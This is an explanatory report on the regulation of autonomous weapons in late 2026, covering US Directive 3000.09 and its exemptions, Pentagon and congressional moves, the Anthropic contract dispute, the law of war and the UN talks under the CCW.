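Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim that Maven has reduced civilian harm. A rise in civilian deaths would not prove that Maven increased harm either, because the number of deaths also depends on how heavily a force bombs and where. Armed forces that say a person always decides could publish how often that person refuses approval.

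## What United States policy requires and exempts

The Pentagon controls automatic fire mainly when it develops and buys weapons. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before full development begins and again before troops receive it, unless it belongs to one of four exempt classes. The exemptions cover a gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles, but not a drone that hunts for vehicles by itself. Officials may still approve such a drone, because the policy bans no weapon outright.

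### The text in force

These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. In late July Tan described the update as still pending, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the department may have replaced it without an announcement, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

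NSPM-11 gives little indication of what an update would change. It orders a yearly review of the directive to keep up with AI, and it requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervised automatic mode could meet that definition.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty update weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. A country that hosts American forces might then close its bases or airspace to them. An adversary who understood this could try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

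### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unexploded munitions, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser- or wire-guided missiles. The CAPTOR mine is therefore excluded, although it chooses its own target. An attack drone that a pilot steers to impact through a fibre-optic cable is probably excluded too.

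The 2023 text also excludes systems that are not weapons. On an ordinary reading, this leaves out headquarters software such as the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets for many different weapons but fires none of them. The directive would then require careful review of a drone that chooses which lorry to attack, but not of a program whose target lists officers use to approve hundreds of strikes in a day. Gallego asked about mistaken recommendations from such software as well as mistakes by weapons, and an update that kept this exclusion would address only the weapons.

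The directive sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all the weapons it covers, including exempt ones. Controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and they must give feedback on the system's status. Better displays might have helped in the Karbala and Gettysburg accidents, but Patriot and Aegis had already been in service for years, and no design rule can ensure that tests reproduce the confusion of a real attack.

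### Two approvals by senior officials

Three officials must approve the weapon at each of the two reviews. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the review before fielding.

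Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and keeps an attack within the time and area the commander intends. They must also consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and they need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, tests must have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon, and must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in an unintended way. Operators need training that explains the system's limits, lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

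The first approval is required before formal development, which begins after the preliminary design review or, in major programmes, at a decision point called Milestone B. Engineers can therefore do early research and build experimental models without it. The second approval is required before fielding, which covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments. Taking ten experimental drones into combat to see how they perform counts as fielding, so a unit would need the second approval first.

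A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. This matters for machine-learned target recognition, because a network that works in a desert may fail in a town. But the Department of Defense does not define "substantially". A programme manager who retrains a recognition network every week must decide each time whether the change is substantial, and has an incentive to conclude that it is not, because that avoids another review.

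### The four exempt classes

The table sets out which weapons can skip the senior reviews.

| Exempt weapon | What it may attack | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | People or equipment | An operator selects the targets |
| Supervised defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them | Equipment | Local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
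| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Equipment | The vehicle or vessel is on an operational deployment |
| Weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer | Equipment | A separate directive on non-lethal weapons applies |

"Supervised" means an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive sets no minimum for how much time the operator must have to do this. A crew can switch off a tank's protection system but can hardly stop a shot already under way, so it is debatable whether the system meets the definition.

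Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual procurement approvals. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending people, because it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical. A turret protecting an empty robot boat could therefore be exempt even if it fired automatically at slow-moving, crewed speedboats, because a speedboat counts as equipment. The law of war and the rules of engagement might well forbid the shot. But the case for automatic fire rests on the need for speed and on protecting a crew, and this exemption can apply when neither is at stake.

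### Three weapons put through the procedure

The first example is a gun like Phalanx on a crewed warship. The directive excludes unguided munitions, but it covers this system as a whole because the gun's radar and computer select the target. The system is autonomous in automatic mode, but it is exempt if an operator can stop it and it defends the ship against equipment arriving too fast or in too large a number for people to handle. The exemption would be harder to justify if the automatic mode were meant for a single slow drone, which is neither a saturation attack nor obviously time-critical.

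A loitering munition that searches a valley for military lorries is autonomous, because its crew has chosen a type of vehicle and the munition selects the particular target. Since it is not defending anything, senior officials must approve it twice. If the munition instead proposes each lorry to an operator who confirms it, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. It loses the exemption if its software also has an area-search mode, even if crews seldom use that mode. An update that adds such a mode to an ordinary attack drone makes it a new autonomous weapon for the purposes of the review. The rule therefore already covers the sudden change by update that Mako worries about, if somebody reports the update.

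The third case is a sentry gun aimed at people. If a remote operator picks out each person and fires, the gun is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though its targets are human. If the gun has a mode that fires at people without an operator, it needs the review, even with a supervisor at the console and even in defence of a base, because people are not materiel targets. The directive does not prohibit such a gun, and three officials could approve it if they found that it allowed appropriate human judgment and met the other criteria.

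Whether a counter-drone turret is exempt can depend on what it fires at. Automatic fire at drones attacking a manned outpost would normally be exempt, but automatic fire at the infantry behind them would not. Regional commanders must ensure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

### What changed in 2023

ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". That is a fair description of the definitions and the basic design, which kept two senior reviews and the same standard of human judgment, but the revision also expanded some of the exemptions.

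| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt supervised defences | Any, except people | Equipment |
| Position of the defending weapon | On board the crewed ship or vehicle, or in static defence of a base | May also be elsewhere, connected by a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment |
| Armed uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
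| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Waiver of the senior review | Could not cover the legal review | No such limit |

The Department of Defense's 2012 text let supervised weapons defend bases and ships "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text replaced this phrase with "materiel targets". Neither version exempts a sentry gun that fires at people, but the new wording makes clear that the exemption covers weapons that target crewed aircraft and vehicles. Under the old wording, a lawyer could have argued that a system that selects a piloted jet also selects the pilot. The new wording removes that argument because a jet is plainly materiel.

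Networked defence matters more because a launcher can now protect a base from a hill several kilometres away, using another unit's radar, and still be exempt. This arrangement may give its operators more time, but the person supervising the weapon may know the situation only through the network. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado depended partly on such a link.

In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not attack anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no equivalent rule, but a drone built to start choosing targets when its link fails still goes to senior review, because its autonomous mode disqualifies it from the exemption. Under the 2012 text it would have gone to the same review for breaking the rule. The need for review is therefore unchanged, although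 the omission looks like the largest relaxation because jamming is the main reason to let a drone finish an attack alone. The 2023 text did remove a plain instruction to designers, which was easier for engineers to follow, and for outsiders to check, than a decision made in a closed meeting.

Another edit replaced "human operator" with "operator" in several places. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change did not let a machine supervise the weapon.

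### Testing and waivers

Every covered weapon needs tests of its hardware and software against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, and for weapons with AI they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Changes made after the first operational tests also need testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The 2023 text gives the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, more say over how much follow-up testing each change requires.

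The department sets no numerical standard for meeting these duties. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That caveat is sensible, since a gun that never fires cannot stop an incoming missile. But an acceptable level could be one mistake in a million engagements or one in a hundred, and the officials who approve a weapon do not have to publish the level they chose.

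The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and any of the four officials involved may request a waiver. The waiver clause sets no time limit and requires no public announcement. The 2012 clause expressly preserved the legal review, but the 2023 clause does not. A separate part of the directive still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver does not extend to that part or to the testing rules. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces lawmakers' draft requirement that the defense secretary give notice of such waivers.

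In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that use AI to identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects told the auditors that their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

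Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that officials treat as guidance, not from the directive itself. But monitoring is one of the things senior officials are supposed to verify before they field an autonomous weapon. If a project's staff do not monitor its recogniser, they may not learn that it has become less accurate until after a mistake.

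### Arguments for and against the standard

Defenders of the directive see its flexibility as a strength because it covers human judgment in design, testing, training and activation as well as firing. Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 text came out that it sets requirements for these weapons but does not prohibit developing any particular one. Supporters can also point out that two rounds of senior approval are an obstacle, which gives a programme manager a reason to keep an operator in control of each shot.

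Human Rights Watch has objected to this approach since *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that nobody would be properly accountable for what they did. A review does not meet this objection, because it can end in approval. The word "appropriate" also does not set a clear limit that critics could hold the department to. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

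The disagreement is smallest over weapons like Phalanx and largest over those that search for people or vehicles on land. The directive's flexibility is justified for the defensive guns, but its value for the others depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the public has almost no evidence about that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. If the reviewers have sent many designs back, the defenders are right that the process is demanding. If they have reviewed hardly any weapons, programmes may be avoiding autonomy or interpreting the exemptions generously.

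### New guidance in 2026

The Pentagon's April revision of its targeting doctrine goes further than the directive in discussing weapons without a person in the loop. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm.

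Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This can be reconciled with the doctrine because the official was speaking about the present, while the doctrine describes a possible future. It is also compatible with automatic fire today if "critical operational decisions" means activating a weapon rather than firing it, but the statement does not define the phrase. Doctrine does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, so a completely autonomous system would still have to pass the directive's reviews or qualify for an exemption.

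Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September more immediately affects what troops receive. The department's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

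Many automatic counter-drone weapons are already exempt from senior review, because a drone is equipment and a drone attack may leave little time. For these weapons, the main checks left are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the memorandum shortens. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. An official who doubts a turret's software will therefore find it easier to grant an interim approval than to refuse. There is a good argument for this pressure, since drones can kill soldiers while a request is pending, but faults that take longer than ten days to find may go unnoticed.

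Two days after that memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole military. The command does not exist yet, but a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and schedules initial operations for 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create such a command himself, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains.

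Public plans for the command concern money, training and procurement. They do not change who approves a shot, but they could put pressure on the reviews. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. The 2023 directive counts combat use as fielding, but not competitions or exercises, so an autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes would need approval before its combat performance could be judged.

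### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that Anthropic was blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

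Anthropic's condition was stricter than American policy, which allows a fully autonomous weapon that has passed the required reviews. NSPM-11 later set policy against suppliers imposing such conditions. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

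The government is reasonably concerned that a supplier might withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. Elected leaders and the officers under them also answer for the use of force in a way that a company does not. But a developer may know of weaknesses in its model that a commander cannot see, and the Pentagon cannot lift a contractual ban on a use by itself. Without such bans, the remaining restraints on autonomous weapons are the law and the department's own directive, which a deputy secretary can waive and a new secretary can rewrite.

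### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove that weakness by turning the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it approved on 10 June 2026, would do so for the review process. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Liang reports, tries to specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record its target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

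Two of these provisions would change more than their wording suggests. Records of target selection, if they survive the explosion, would help investigators establish whether a person approved a strike. A requirement that operators can always intervene would be hard to meet for a munition that searches an area without a radio link. Applying it to every autonomous weapon would rule out designs for which the directive only requires a review, but if lawmakers exempted weapons that lose their link, the requirement would have little effect on the drones that raise the most concern.

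The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a robotics command much like the one Hegseth later announced. Testing could become a bottleneck, because the bill makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter text on 5 June, the day of the president's order. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the department decide how to resolve most of them.

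## Other states' rules and international law

No rule of international law requires a person to approve each shot. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and decide attacks, and governments disagree about whether those people can fulfil those duties before they switch a weapon on. The disagreement matters a great deal for a drone that hunts for soldiers but little for a gun that shoots at missiles. In November 2026, a UN conference extended its talks on the subject until 2028 without settling whether any new rules will be legally binding.

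### What the law demands of any attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine have joined it. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States and Israel accept its core rules on attacks as customary law that binds every state.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object qualifies as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at that time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bus qualifies only while it is used to carry troops, and it regains its protection when it returns to civilian use. An attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must assume that he is.

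The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", and civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to weigh them.

The rule on precautions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. A separate rule forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

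The detailed rules cover attacks on land targets. For fighting at sea or in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" and otherwise leaves the older law of naval and air warfare in place. The rules are therefore less detailed for a ship's gun firing at a missile over open water than for a drone attacking a target in a village.

### Do these duties need a person at the moment of attack?

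Many governments and campaigners argue that the duties require human judgement in practice, even though no article mentions a human in the loop. Machines have no legal duties, and a commander cannot transfer his own to them. A person who activates a weapon without knowing which target it will strike, as A News describes, can hardly verify the target or weigh the harm to people nearby. Nor can anyone fulfil the duty to call off an attack if nobody is watching and nobody can reach the weapon.

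The opposing argument is that people can do all of this in advance. An officer can study an area, confirm that nothing harmless there would meet the weapon's criteria, estimate the harm, and limit the weapon to that area for twenty minutes. The legal test is whether his decision was reasonable given the information he had, as it is for a gunner who shells a trench he cannot see. If tests show that the software confuses civilian and military vehicles less often than tired soldiers do, using it may be the better precaution.

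The number of human assessments needed depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose an officer switches on an automatic mode for half an hour and the weapon fires six times. If the attack is the whole half hour, one human assessment covers it. If each engagement is a separate attack, someone should have assessed all six, and the officer could do that beforehand only if he could foresee what each would involve. That is plausible for six shells falling on the same base, but much less so for a loitering munition that spends nine hours over farmland. The Protocol also forbids attackers from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, so a commander cannot treat a town as a single target by drawing a box around it on a map.

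### An incoming missile and a person with a rifle

An incoming missile is an easy case for both arguments. It is military by nature, carries nobody and cannot surrender. Civilian harm comes mainly from falling debris, stray rounds or a misidentified aircraft, and a captain can take precautions against much of this before the raid. Waiting for a person to approve the shot may lead to deaths, and it is hardly a feasible precaution if the delay would sink the ship. The captain remains responsible for what he should have known, so the good record of the gun's software does not excuse him if he leaves the automatic mode on under a busy airway with a faulty IFF set.

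A person with a rifle is much harder to classify. He may be an enemy soldier, a policeman, a herdsman guarding his animals, or an army medic, whom the law protects and allows to carry a light weapon for self-defence. Suppose software detects armed people perfectly, and 60 of the 100 armed people in a district are enemy fighters. A weapon that attacked everyone it detected would still aim 40% of its attacks at people who are not enemy fighters. Better cameras would not help, because the software detects whether a person is armed, not whether he is an enemy fighter.

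Along a trench line that civilians left months ago, the remaining risk is mostly that the weapon will attack soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. The Protocol protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A defender of the weapon would say that nobody could have recognised the surrender, just as a distant gunner could not. A critic would answer that the army sent a weapon with a camera and arranged for nobody to see the images. The critic's case is stronger if a pilot could have marked the target instead. If jamming made that impossible, the law is unclear.

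### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore attach conditions, such as allowing crews to use a target recogniser against ships in open water but not near a port. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders may not know whether a review took place.

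The argument that a tested machine can satisfy the law depends on this review, and testing for rare errors takes a lot of trials. If a weapon completes n independent trials without a mistake, the usual statistical bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about

highest plausible error rate = 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a mistake, the true error rate could still be one in 100. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. The result would apply only to places and objects like those in the trials.

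Retraining the software can also make a review out of date. A UN draft of December 2025 included a request for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. By September 2026, France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the agreed text, and the United States said the experts needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in March that Article 36 reviews are already a legal obligation and that the draft's other requirements should become legal rules too.

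### What other governments forbid and require

Most governments say that people must keep control of weapons, but they mean different things by control.

| State | What it rejects | What it requires | Existing air defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Live supervision, or limits that people set in advance | Acceptable under either form of control |
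| France | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | A chain of command that keeps control | Not autonomous weapons, under its 2016 definition |
| Germany | Lethal weapons wholly outside human control | Human control | Outside that category while people command them |
| Israel | Nothing beyond existing law | Human judgement during the weapon's life | No special limits |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Human control, in a form each state chooses | No special limits |
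| China | Weapons that meet all five of its conditions | People able to suspend the weapon at any time | Acceptable while people can stop them |
| Ukraine | By press accounts, autonomous final attacks on people | Not clear from those accounts | An operator picks each target for its new interceptor drones |

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, sets out Britain's position. It is nearly as flexible as the American policy, because an officer can meet its requirement for human involvement by setting a weapon's target type, area and time limit, without approving any shot. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Britain might allow AI to select targets. Britain did not address this possibility in its statement at UN talks that September. The change would alter British practice but not necessarily contradict the 2022 policy, which already accepts control through limits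 set in advance.

France and Germany use stricter language, but the weapons they reject hardly exist, because no army is likely to want a weapon that ignores its own commanders. In 2021, a French military ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, weapons in which software takes some decisions within limits set by commanders. Germany's coalition agreement of the same year rejected lethal weapons that are entirely outside human control. The two governments' policies on weapons that search an area within commanders' orders matter more, and both favour regulating these weapons. Germany has also pressed for a broad definition so that regulation does not cover too few of them.

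China's definition is the narrowest. Under its 2022 paper to the UN talks, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions: it can kill, runs without human intervention through its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Phalanx does not meet this definition because it has an off switch. A Harpy that nobody can recall does not meet it either, because it attacks only certain radar signals and does not learn. Since the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, a ban using this definition would add almost nothing. China can therefore support a ban in public while it develops most kinds of autonomous weapon.

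Russia openly rejects new limits on these weapons. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for limits and that the weapons can reduce harm to civilians, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Israel has long told the UN talks that existing law is enough. Press accounts of Ukraine's restriction disagree about how much it covers.

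### What the UN experts agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. A group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September it adopted a list of "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states joined the consensus.

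The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, shows the structure. (GGE is the expert group and LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It prohibits using one whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures that states should take:

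- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission limits by itself, including through learning in action;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A ship's gun can easily meet these conditions because it fires at equipment close to the ship and the crew can turn it off. A Harpy could meet most of them too, because self-destruction is an alternative to a radio link. None of the measures requires a person to approve each engagement.

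The December draft does not exempt defensive weapons and says only that states may later exclude "certain types of systems". Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's intended purpose or main function, which might have excluded missile defences. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on the last day that the group had not adopted those proposals and that the definition depends on capability. On that reading, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, and it arguably remains one when the crew fires it manually, because it can still fire by itself.

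States also disagreed over the word "lethal". South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the opening sentence of the definition, while Panama objected that the word has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. The December draft keeps "lethal" in the name but covers weapons that crews use only to destroy objects. Without that clause, the owner of an anti-missile gun could have argued that the definition doesn't cover it because it kills nobody.

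The longest argument in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the final session, was about fire-and-forget weapons. The definition excludes a weapon if people have already determined its target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this phrase means a particular formation that people have identified, not a class of target such as a model of tank. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because a weapon sent against a specific group might still choose among its members.

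Ireland and Brazil saw a loophole in the clause. The longer a weapon flies and the farther it searches, the less reliable a person's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. That would address Tan's case of a drone swarm that reaches a tank formation after the tanks have scattered. The understanding that the chair read out includes no time limit, so a commander could still argue that his approval covers the tanks wherever they go.

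The final text is weaker than the drafts. Austria said that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were lost. France regretted the absence of reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system may change its own mission, technical details of testing, and practical rules on accountability. The delegates' wording also changed. The December draft required "human judgement and control", but in September the American and Turkish delegates spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" may apply only to "judgment". Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If indirect control includes limits set before launch, the text allows both approval at launch and supervised automatic fire.

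### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed going beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use, confine them mostly to places without civilians, and require that a person supervise them and have time to intervene.

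ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned part of this into treaty language in August. One clause would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Another clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, but the July draft dropped it.

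The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary. The clause on objects has a simpler purpose, which is to exclude targets whose use can change quickly. A bus that carries troops at noon may carry civilians by the time a weapon detects it, but a tank will not become a civilian vehicle in that time.

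The table applies three of these texts to the same weapons. "Covered" means that a text treats the weapon as autonomous, whether or not the text bans it.

| Weapon and use | UN experts' definition, as the chair read it | China's unacceptable weapons | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | Covered | Not covered | Allowed within limits |
| Missile fired at one tank formation the crew has identified | Not covered | Not covered | Not banned |
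| Harpy searching for military radars | Covered | Not covered | Allowed only within strict limits |
| Gun firing automatically at a civilian speedboat used in an attack | Covered | Not covered | Not allowed |
| Drone searching an area for soldiers | Covered | Only if it meets all five conditions | Banned |

The proposal would allow the best-justified uses of automatic fire and ban the most dangerous ones, but it would also rule out some useful defences. A navy could not fire automatically at a swarm of fishing boats loaded with explosives, because the boats are military only by use. The American directive might exempt the same defence from senior review. Because the proposal's rule is about objects, it also does not protect the people inside them. An autonomous weapon could still attack a manned warship, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, because both are military by nature.

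It would not prevent misidentification either, because a gun like Phalanx does not check whether an object is military by nature.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Most governments wanted to turn the experts' list of elements into binding rules. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the experts to finish the list "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called for the talks to advance to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, counts 163 votes in favour and nine abstentions. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

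Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, offered a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Switzerland was open to a mix of binding rules and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but said it would work with others on a mandate everyone could accept.

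The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating. Panama doubted that another round of discussion was worth the money, and suggested that the experts meet for at most five days if the conference would not agree to negotiate.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing protocols.

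Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding text by the end of 2026. The ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but a majority matters little when decisions require consensus.

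The mandate may limit what the talks can produce. According to A News, the instrument is to address how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". A text that only explains existing law would leave out the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which goes beyond that law. The decision to keep talking creates no new restriction, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes, so for at least two more years these weapons remain under the general law of war and each state's own policy.

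### The objections to binding rules

Opponents mainly argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia holds that states should decide for themselves how people exercise control. Turkey went further on the experts' last day, saying that their work should never become the basis of a binding instrument. It also said that the text creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct human control, and does not stop a weapon from acting by itself within limits that a person has authorised, including to protect itself. Austria replies that letting each government decide what control means leads to inconsistent interpretations and weakens the law they all claim to follow. The table of national positions supports Austria, since seven governments can all promise human control and still permit quite different weapons.

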